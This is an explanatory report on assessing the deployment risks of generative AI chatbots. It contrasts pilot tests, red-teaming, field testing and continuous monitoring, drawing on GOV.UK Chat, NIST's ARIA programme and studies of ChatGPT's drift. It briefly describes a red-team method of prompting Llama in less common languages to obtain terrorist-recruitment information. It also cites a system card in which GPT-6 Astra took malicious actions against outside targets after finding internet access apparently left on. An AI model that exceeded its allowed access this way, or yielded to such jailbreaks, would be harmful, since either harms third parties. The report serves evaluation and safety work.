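# Assessing the deployment risks of generative AI: alternatives to fixed pilot tests and one-off red-teaming

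## Pilot tests, red-teaming and deployment risk

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to a request. Most of those that answer questions use a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate an answer a few characters at a time. Before companies and governments release such systems to employees and the public, they want evidence that the systems will not do much harm. They usually get it from a pilot test, in which a limited group of people uses the system for a limited period, and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. If both go well, the organisation releases the system.

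The exercises end and the use goes on. Assessing deployment risk means estimating what will go wrong in that later use, and how badly.

### The model and the system built on it

A model is the trained program by itself, which takes in text and produces text. A system is the model together with the instructions, documents, tools and filters around it, and the people who use it. Members of the public rarely interact with a model on its own, so deployment risk is a property of the whole system.

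Suppose an agency that pays food and housing benefits wants a chatbot on its website and expects 50,000 questions a month. Its chatbot has the same main parts as GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service built to answer questions about public services. The agency rents a model from a supplier and does no training of its own. It writes standing instructions that restrict the model to official guidance. When a claimant types a question, a search tool finds relevant passages in the agency's documents and sends them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. One filter blocks improper questions before they reach the model, and another checks the draft answer before the claimant sees it. The claimant then reads the answer on a phone, decides whether to believe it, and either applies for the benefit or gives up.

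A fault in any of these parts can produce a bad outcome even when the model works perfectly. If the search tool returns last year's income limits, even a faultless model will repeat them. The document store also has about 100,000 pages, with changes every day, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record of that tool by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) shows how much a model's performance depends on the system around it. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran twelve models on 230 questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and scored each answer against criteria that benefits experts had approved. With a single message and no tools, the models met 28.2% of the criteria on average. Without any retraining, they met 58.4% when they could search the web and ask the claimant follow-up questions, and most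 of the gain came from the follow-up questions. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, went from 36.6% to 68.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model marked the answers, and it agreed with the experts on only 80.6% of a sample of criteria. However, the same model marked every condition, so marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap of thirty points.

Testing a chatbot alone also can't establish how accurate people will be when they use it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question test on SNAP rules. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of those suggestions were right. Caseworkers working alone scored 49%. Those who saw suggestions that were right 96 to 100% of the time scored about 76%, so the chatbot's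 accuracy would have overstated the accuracy of their answers by about 20 points. On easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot mostly got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The suggestions were scripted and appeared whether or not caseworkers wanted them, so the experiment can't show when a busy caseworker would choose to consult a chatbot.

### What deployment risk means

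Deployment risk is how likely a harmful outcome is when a system is in real use, combined with how bad that outcome would be. This follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition set out in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), except that NIST also counts good consequences.

Both halves of the definition do work. Say that the benefits chatbot gives wrong office hours in one answer out of 100. That makes 500 wrong answers a month, and each costs a claimant perhaps £5 in bus fare, or £2,500 in all. Say that it also tells an eligible family that they don't qualify, in one answer out of 5,000. That makes ten a month, but if each family loses £3,000 the harm is £30,000. The error that is fifty times rarer does twelve times the damage, and an overall accuracy score would hardly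 register it. (Plenty of harms have no sensible price, which makes the sum harder to do without making severity matter less.)

The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested general-purpose models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026), one model's answer wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died. An eligible guardian who trusted that answer would have had no reason to apply.

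### The questions that different tests answer

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models or systems. The benefits agency might use one to choose among three models it could rent. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) say that benchmarks allow consistent and reproducible comparisons, but warn that a test score may not correspond to what the model's users care about.

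A *pilot test* is a limited trial of a system in one intended use, with tasks, measures and duration fixed beforehand. The agency runs one to learn whether the chatbot does its job acceptably for these users over this period. GOV.UK Chat's trial in a mobile app was limited to 2,000 users and four weeks, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions. A longer trial can reveal things that a single session would not. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles and notes that usage tended to decline. It also describes a randomised trial in which the chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy.

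*Red-teaming* is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail or break its rules. Before GOV.UK Chat's 2024 trial, staff from across government tried to "jailbreak" it, or trick it past its safeguards (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The agency's red team might pose as a claimant and try to get instructions for hiding income.

*Field testing* means observing ordinary people who use the system in realistic conditions and are not trying to break it. In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) use red-teaming to find out how many violations testers can produce and under what conditions the safeguards fail. They use field testing to find out how often users come across helpful or harmful material in regular use, and what those users intend to do about it.

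These labels can overlap. "Pilot" describes the limits of a trial, and "field testing" describes what the people in it are doing, so a pilot includes field testing if claimants ask their own questions from home, but not if staff read questions from a script.

### Finding a failure and measuring its prevalence

GOV.UK Chat went live on 15 May 2026 with a measured accuracy of 90%. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, then asked it whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot's answer was that the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, parents lose eligibility at £100,000.

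The 90% accuracy figure is consistent with the childcare answer. Neidle knew where the rules have a cliff edge and tested the chatbot there. His test showed that the failure exists, which gives engineers something to fix, but not how many parents receive that answer. The 90% doesn't show this either, because it averages over all topics. It also doesn't mean that one answer in ten is harmful. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many "inaccurate" answers dealt with part of a question and left out the rest.

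*Prevalence* is the share of real interactions in which a given misbehaviour occurs. Evaluators can measure it directly by drawing conversations at random from real use and having a grader, either a person or a model, label each one. If the grader finds 4 bad answers in a random sample of 1,000 from the benefits chatbot, the estimate is 0.4%, or about 200 a month. The choice of denominator matters, because if all four came from the 50 people in the sample who asked about shared custody, the figure for that group is 8%.

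A red team's success rate has a different denominator, namely the attempts that the red team chose to make. To turn it into prevalence one needs a second number:

prevalence = (share of real questions that raise the situation) × (chance of failure in that situation)

Suppose the agency's red-teamers find that the chatbot miscounts the household in 8 of 10 tries when a claimant describes shared custody. If 1 real question in 500 describes shared custody, the prevalence of this error is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016, or about 80 wrong answers a month. If no claimant ever raises the subject, the prevalence is zero. The red team can't tell which case applies, because its tests don't measure how often claimants describe shared custody. The 80% failure rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only ten tries and carries over only if claimants phrase the question much as the red-teamers did.

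It therefore makes sense to use the methods in sequence. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar recommend starting with red-teaming to collect failures, then using benchmarks once it is clear what needs measuring.

Real users sometimes include attackers, so a pilot can also measure how often attacks occur. GOV.UK Chat's two public pilots logged 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,500 questions, or one for every 52, and the Government Digital Service says that its safeguards stopped all of them. That is a good result, but it covers only the people who happened to try. Any such count also leaves out attempts that nobody recognised, and one of those might well have succeeded.

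An organisation doesn't always need to know how often a system fails before it acts. New York City released a chatbot for business owners in 2023. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), journalists who tested it in 2024 got answers that would have led an employer to take a cut of workers' tips, or a landlord to turn away tenants with housing vouchers. A city has reason to correct advice to break the law, however rarely its chatbot gives it.

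### Static, repeated, continuous and adaptive

People who criticise one-off tests often call for "dynamic" or "continuous" evaluation as though these were the same. Four properties need separate names.

- A *static* evaluation has questions and timing that the evaluator sets in advance and does not alter in response to results or to later changes.
- A *repeated* evaluation happens more than once.
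- A *continuous* evaluation goes on repeating throughout a system's use.
- In an *adaptive* evaluation, earlier results or observed changes decide what the evaluator tests next, or when.

A test cannot be both static and adaptive, but either kind can be run once or repeatedly. Here is how some evaluations of the benefits chatbot fit these categories.

| Evaluation | Static | Repeated | Continuous | Adaptive |
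|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fixed questions, once, before launch | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same 500 questions every night while the chatbot is in service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A red-teamer who changes tactics during a two-day exercise | No | No | No | Yes |
| A random 200 live conversations every week | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 500 questions again whenever the supplier changes the model | No | Yes | Only as often as the model changes | Yes, in its timing |
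| A nightly run, to which staff add questions on any topic that went badly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nightly run of 500 fixed questions misleads people most. It will catch a sudden collapse in performance on those questions, but if claimants start asking about a new benefit, the score will stay just as reassuring because none of the questions cover it. The red-teamer follows up every weakness she finds, but only for two days.

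The content of the weekly sample of live conversations changes as claimants change, but the rule for choosing conversations stays the same whatever the graders find, so the sample is neither static nor adaptive. Vals AI repeats its test by putting the same 230 benefits questions to new models as they appear, but the testing is not continuous, because no run follows a single chatbot through its time in service. The best score rose from 68.1% in the June 2026 study to 76.9% by October.

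These problems matter more because systems often change after they are tested. For example, a chatbot that the US government launched on 29 September 2026 at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, but within two days it had stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

### How the two exercises became the gate before release

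Pilot tests and red-teaming are both older than generative AI. Software companies have long run "beta tests", in which a limited group tries an unfinished product, and AI developers borrowed red-teaming from cybersecurity, where organisations hire people to probe their networks before real attackers do. GOV.UK Chat closely followed this pattern of testing before release. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, which included a red-team exercise. A dozen users then tried the service, and after that the team invited 1,000. Two public pilots followed, the first with 10,136 users on the web and the second with 641 in the government's app, and the team cited their findings when it opened the service to all users of the app. The team also monitors the live service automatically, according to the Government Digital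 Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Fixed pilot tests and one-off red-teaming probably appeal partly for administrative reasons. Someone has to approve a release on a particular day, and each ends with a document that person can sign.

Government rules have reinforced the habit. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memoranda on AI under both Biden and Trump. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace them to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The memoranda list practices an agency must have in place before it may use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about access to services, these include testing before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*).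 OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report each use of AI as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired, which makes the pilot an official stage.

A pilot of limited scale and duration may be exempt from the required practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. This exemption is reasonable for a small, short trial, but calling a deployment a pilot doesn't guarantee that it is either. New York released its chatbot to the city's businesses and took it down more than two years later, in early February 2026, with a notice that the "beta test" had ended.

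## What a pilot or red-team exercise shows about one use

An organisation can learn a lot from a fixed test about the use it covers. Testers can put the same questions to a system before and after a repair, count the failures and trace each one to a conversation that engineers can read. They can do this before anyone depends on the answers. A NIST pilot shows how much such testing can find, and how much the result depends on who asks the questions and who marks the answers.

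### NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot

NIST's ARIA programme studies what happens when people use AI systems. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggesting food that fitted the user's diet and preferences (Meal Planner), and helping to plan a trip (Pathfinder).

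NIST (2025) uses these harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. An application that reveals how a series ends has failed to withhold information, which in another setting might be private or dangerous. Meal Planner represents faults in personalisation, such as harmful bias, and Pathfinder represents false statements made with confidence. These tasks let people test without causing harm, but the results don't necessarily apply to the more serious risks, since a model might protect medical records well and television plots badly.

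Each application went through three levels of testing. The first, model testing, used a fixed script. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts, nearly all about cooking hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a budget of $50.

At the second level, red-teaming, an application could break its rules by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. A red-teamer could therefore succeed by getting the planner to provide a recipe with a forbidden ingredient or to refuse a reasonable request. Counting such refusals as failures is sensible, because otherwise an application could pass by refusing everything.

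The third level was field testing. People planned meals or trips to suit their own preferences and continued until they felt they had what they needed.

The red-teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. This gave NIST both expert judgements and the testers' impressions, which sometimes diverged. In the published TV Spoilers example, the field testers' score for revealed spoilers was 0.0 out of 10, the lowest possible risk, while annotators scored rule violations in the field sessions at 3.26. Some of those violations may have been needless refusals. But someone who hasn't watched a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler, just as a claimant may leave satisfied with wrong advice about a benefit.

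### How the conversations become a score

NIST combines the judgements in a "measurement tree", a diagram in which each score summarises the scores below it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Branching Out*. They convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and combine the answers to each question. They then combine the question scores into one score for annotators and one for testers, and average those two to score each level of testing. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

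For the Meal Planner application, the calculation runs as follows.

1. In model testing, annotators' answers gave 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for not addressing the request, 5.33 for rule violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. The average is 6.30. There are no testers' impressions to add, because this level ran from a script.
2. In red-teaming, the annotators' score was 3.74 and the testers' was 3.05, which average to 3.39.
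3. In field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the testers' was 2.03, which average to 2.80.
4. The highest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 is 6.30, so that is the overall score.

The same procedure produced these results for the three published examples.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
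| Overall (highest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Using the highest of the three levels' scores as the overall score keeps two reassuring results from hiding a bad one. If NIST had averaged the levels instead, Meal Planner's overall score would have been 4.16. The drawback of using the highest score is that a fluke at one level can determine the overall score, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that Meal Planner's high model-testing scores come from small samples.

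The highest risk score came from red-teaming for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and model testing for Meal Planner. If the Pathfinder developer had used only the script, it would have seen a score of 0.72 and no out-of-date information, whereas annotators scored out-of-date information at 3.18 in the red-teaming sessions. These differences are a good reason to use all three kinds of testing before release.

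### Why the levels disagree

Annotators answered more questions about the red-teaming and field sessions than about the scripted ones, but that difference doesn't explain the gaps. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, Meal Planner averages 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red-teaming and 2.84 in field testing. Pathfinder averages 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13.

Pathfinder did better on its script than in red-teaming, as one would expect. The script contained five ordinary questions about a weekend trip to Baltimore, while the red-teamers were trying to make the application invent landmarks or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Meal Planner, more surprisingly, did better in red-teaming than on scripted questions about hot dogs.

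Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed faults that annotators noticed in model testing, the application handled isolated automated prompts badly, or the script didn't resemble real meal planning. Missed faults can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also gave the field sessions a much lower risk score than the scripted ones. The script seems a plausible cause, because some of its prompts make sense in a conversation but would confuse almost anyone who received them on their own. Two begin "Ok, thanks", and another asks whether the ingredients should include cheese.

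NIST says that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column represents a different application and task, so the scores also don't show that the Pathfinder application is safer than the Meal Planner one. A difference between 2.88 and 6.30 could mean a worse application or a harder task, and NIST would have to give both applications the same task to find out which. The scores also lack margins of error, so even within a column, a small gap such as the one between Meal Planner's 3.39 and 2.80 may be noise. The pilot's scoring drew on only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers.

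NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification or oversight. Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex. The detailed scores are more useful than the total because they show the Meal Planner developer that the first thing to investigate is why the application failed to do what its makers claimed. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

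### How labelling changes the result

Each of these scores depends on someone's judgement about what counts as a failure. In ARIA 0.1, four annotators made 964 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules. NIST published the counts before and after calibration, a step meant to make annotators apply the labels consistently.

| Did the application break its rules? | Before calibration | After calibration |
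|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Before calibration, 185 of the 630 clear answers (29%) were "yes". After calibration, 49 of the 267 clear answers (18%) were "yes". An organisation that had decided beforehand to reject any application with a violation rate above 25% would have rejected the applications based on the first rate and accepted them based on the second.

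Calibration may not account for the whole drop. The second count is much smaller, so it may cover a different mix of dialogues. The size of the drop also depends on the denominator, since dividing the original 185 by all 964 judgements gives a rate of 19%, almost the same as after calibration. None of these percentages measures prevalence, because they combine scripted questions, deliberate attacks and ordinary use.

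*The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, a set of slides by Amironesei, describes NIST's procedure for reducing this problem. Annotators receive training, apply the labels, give feedback and calibrate, and a second reviewer checks quality. The benefits agency could do a small version of this in a day or two. Two graders would label the same 100 conversations separately, compare their labels and rewrite any instruction they had read differently. They would probably find, for example, that one grader counts an answer as wrong if it omits an exception for students and the other doesn't. They should settle such differences before they grade the pilot, since afterwards everyone will know which definition gives the better result.

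### Singapore's pilot with working applications

ARIA gave its applications invented tasks, whereas a pilot in Singapore tested applications that organisations had built for their own work. The pilot produced 17 case studies. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes four choices that had to be made before testing: which risks matter most, how to measure them, what data to feed in, and who or what should judge the output.

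The organisations' answers to the first question were specific. Changi General Hospital, which used a model to summarise medical reports, worried about wrong facts and wrong recommendations for monitoring patients. Checkmate, a service that checks suspicious messages, worried that attackers would get it to label a fraudulent message as genuine. One priority for Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots to public bodies in Malaysia, was content that might offend local religious and racial sensitivities. A general safety test would probably cover some of these risks badly and miss others.

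The measure depended on the risk. Changi Airport wanted to know whether its virtual assistant turned away legitimate questions, so the measure was the share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, compared outcomes by sex and race.

Testers used standard benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. Those checks usually needed test data specific to the application, and most organisations had little historical data to provide. One team therefore had a language model write questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot used. This is quick, but the questions will tend to be ones that the document answers, in its own wording. Real drivers may well ask about something the document leaves out.

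Other testers looked for unusual cases. Resaro introduced missing values, numerical mistakes and logical errors into 100 typical queries for an application built by Tookitaki. Testers red-teamed Changi Airport's assistant in six areas of content safety. They also ran a large simulation of ordinary but varied requests to check for invented facts, needless refusals and toxic answers.

People supplied all of ARIA's published scores. Language models judged outputs in 14 of the Singapore use cases, and human reviewers took part in 13, often to check the automated scores. AI Verify Foundation regards human experts as the usual gold standard but too slow for large tests. It advises more careful human review the more a judging method relies on probability. That seems right, since the AI marker in Vals AI's benefits test disagreed with experts on about one criterion in five.

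### The CAMLIS exercise

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise as part of the ARIA programme with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on AI safety. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays WIRED's reporting, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Their targets included Meta's Llama model, a generator of video avatars and a security product. In one case, participants wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati and got it to share information about joining terrorist groups.

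Each of those methods gives developers a flaw to fix, but the figure of 139 is hard to use when choosing among the systems. It combines different kinds of product and doesn't come with the number of attempts, which could have been 200 or 20,000. ARIA 0.1's questionnaire included questions on how many attacks red-teamers had tried and how many had succeeded, which at least makes it possible to calculate a success rate.

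NIST never published the report on the event. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. Without the report, outsiders can't check how the team counted its 139 methods, and other organisations that use the same systems can't repeat the tests.

### Who tests, and what a comparison needs

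The Llama failures at CAMLIS also show how much a test's results depend on who the testers are. A team that wrote only in English would have missed these failures and could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed this problem at a workshop in December 2024. In its summary, CSET (2025) points out that a developer chooses testers and scenarios to match the harms it predicts its model might cause. The exercise will probably miss any harm the developer didn't predict. Participants also agreed that red-teaming has no established best practices. A company can say it red-teamed a model whether it hired specialists for a month or gave its own staff an afternoon.

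Among other fixes, CSET proposes running the same attacks on the model with and without its safeguards. Suppose that 40 attacks on the benefits chatbot succeed 8 times with the safeguards off and 6 times with them on. The safeguards stopped only 2 attacks, and another 32 were too weak to succeed even without them. If testers had attacked only the protected version, the safeguards would have appeared to stop 34.

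Another proposal is to measure how much testers must change a prompt to get past the safeguards in each version of a model. If changing three words was enough for the old version and the new one requires a complete rewrite, the safeguards have probably improved, even though both versions eventually failed. CSET also suggests releasing a system to a small group of users to learn how people really behave, and having a body such as NIST publish good testing practices. It mentions legal liability as a possible incentive, but notes that harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify.

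Better measurement won't help if the exercise examines the wrong thing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems and organisations around them. They want red-teamers to question a project at every stage from conception to retirement. At the benefits agency, such a team would first ask whether claimants need a chatbot, or whether a form with an eligibility calculator might do. Later it would examine how the search tool, the filters and the staff could fail together.

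Majumdar and colleagues make six recommendations, starting with studying the whole system, including how its parts interact, and combining red-teaming with ordinary testing. People who know the working environment should tell model testers what to look for, and the testers should report back so that the organisation can reassess its risks. Organisations should also report flaws through a shared channel, so that other users of the same model hear of them, and keep checking for changes in behaviour. They base this argument on the history of military and computer-security exercises rather than an experiment, and concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI. Red-teaming on this scale also risks becoming another name for risk management, with no one person responsible for attacking the system.

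The two sets of proposals conflict somewhat. A standard set of attacks makes results comparable, but testers who only follow a list will miss anything not on it. An agency could reasonably split the time, running the same attacks on every version and then letting its testers try whatever they like.

### When findings arrive too late

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied how organisations treat red-teamers and handle their findings. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described red-teaming that began after the software was built, and four described it happening just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a missed release date.

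One interviewee's team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

Some exercises were narrow enough to avoid this sort of trouble. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Such a test is easy to run, and its results are easy to compare between versions, but a chatbot can pass it while giving terrible advice in polite language. An engineer at an online retailer said of the incentives that her company would aim to be second worst in its industry on safety, to avoid being the worst.

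One interviewee thought that knowing how colleagues had trained a model could also narrow red-teamers' search, because they tended to look for faults along the same lines. Few interviewees drew on research about users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague and differed from person to person. Bringing in specialists didn't always make up for this lack of knowledge about users. Psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, for example, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed some users when a machine administered them.

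Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when changes are easier, and studying both malicious and vulnerable users before deciding what to test. They also think automated red-teaming might help testers persuade their managers, although most of their interviewees didn't trust the current tools. They interviewed only 17 people, mostly young and some recruited through other interviewees, so the study can't show how common these pressures are. The researchers also didn't compare projects that tested early with projects that tested late, so the interviews are better evidence that the pressures exist than that early testing would relieve them. Still, early testing takes little effort to try. The benefits agency could have someone attack its first prototype and decide, before the final exercise, which findings would delay the launch and who has the authority to delay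 it.

### What a good result permits

Suppose the agency has done all this well. Its graders agree on their labels, its red team includes people who speak the claimants' languages, and the pilot produces 1,000 real questions. The graders find no answer that tells an eligible family they don't qualify.

The true rate of that error may still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no such answer in 1,000 questions would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The agency can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, provided the pilot's questions are independent and resemble those that will follow. But at 50,000 questions a month, a rate of 0.3% would affect 150 families a month.

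The earlier example assumed that this error occurs once in 5,000 answers. A pilot of 1,000 questions would miss it 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the agency would need to grade about 15,000 answers. Small pilots are much better at measuring common faults. If one answer in 100 gives the wrong office hours, the agency should expect about ten such answers in a pilot of 1,000 questions.

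The same arithmetic doesn't work for red-teaming. If the chatbot resists all 200 of the red team's attacks, the agency can't conclude that fewer than 1.5% of future attacks will succeed, because those 200 aren't a random sample of future attacks. It can conclude that this team, with the time and methods it had, couldn't break this version. That result is stronger evidence that the safeguards work if the same attacks succeeded with the safeguards off.

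Together, the two results support releasing the tested version to people like those in the pilot, for the kinds of questions they asked. They don't cover a new benefit, a group of claimants who didn't take part in the pilot, or a replacement model from the supplier. Even within the tested use, the agency has reason to check answers more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Based on the results from 1,000 questions, it could let the chatbot give office hours and explain forms, but have a caseworker check any answer that tells a family they don't qualify.

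## Why a passed test may not predict later behaviour

The benefits agency's results support releasing the tested chatbot to people like those who tried it, but they may not still support running it six months later. The case for measuring again rests on four claims.

1. A test result describes one configuration of a system, one set of inputs and one time.
2. All three change while the system is in use.
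3. The changes can push harmful behaviour beyond the margin that the decision allowed.
4. Nobody can know which changes will do so without measuring.

The margin is the difference between the harm the agency expected when it approved the chatbot and the most it was willing to accept. If the four claims hold, the agency can find out whether it is still within that margin only by measuring after release. Each claim has exceptions, which show where an organisation can reasonably measure less.

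### What one result describes

A few words in a model's instructions can greatly change a test result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cybersecurity challenges with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The simulation made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly put the internet out of bounds. An evaluator who used only the stricter wording would have reported a rate about one-thirtieth as high.

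Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. One pass through 500 fixed questions is therefore only a sample of the answers the system might have given. The date of the test also matters, because an answer about income limits that is right in March can be wrong in April.

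Testing is still useful because some results hold beyond the test. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay about OpenAI's 2023 models, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mainly from long and expensive initial training, while developers regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper training afterwards. Proof that a model can do something dangerous should therefore stay valid for as long as the operator uses that model or one built on it, but evidence that the model usually refuses to do it is less durable.

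In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, calls evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety. These views are compatible because a result can support a prediction about later use, but only on the assumption that later use resembles the test, which someone has to check.

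### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known early evidence that systems change after release is a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that powered ChatGPT. Developers who built products on these models had little information about updates. Willison (2023) complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months, although he doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse.

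Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 such questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

GPT-4's apparent collapse in mathematical ability between March and June was measured on 500 numbers that were all prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that never did would have scored zero. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it tested its chatbot only on eligible families,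 because a chatbot that told everyone they qualified would get full marks.

The critics also objected that the coding test counted a program as a failure if the model's output contained anything besides code, without checking whether the code itself was correct. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its programs, so the test counted them as failures.

In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the GPT-4 test and checked the model's code again with the extra text removed.

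| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Told primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as supplied | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions it should have declined | 21% | 5% |
| Answered the same questions inside a known jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
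| Got medical exam questions right | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% is still large, and the revised test is much harder to dismiss. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have been doing more than that. The critics' claim that it almost always said "prime" may reflect their choice of numbers, which excluded any composite with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from a range in which more than half are even. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. Although it was prompted to work step by step, its average response had shrunk from 638 characters to about 4.

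The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but poor evidence that it became less capable. The change still matters to operators, because a company whose software ran GPT-4's code exactly as supplied would have seen failures rise from about half to nine in ten, even though the code had improved.

Some behaviour barely changed. GPT-4's score on visual puzzles rose by about 2 percentage points. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT on 21 benchmarks with monthly and daily tests, mostly found shifts of less than 5%, according to Chen and colleagues. But steady averages can hide changes in individual answers, which matter to a claimant who receives only one. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

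### Pinned versions

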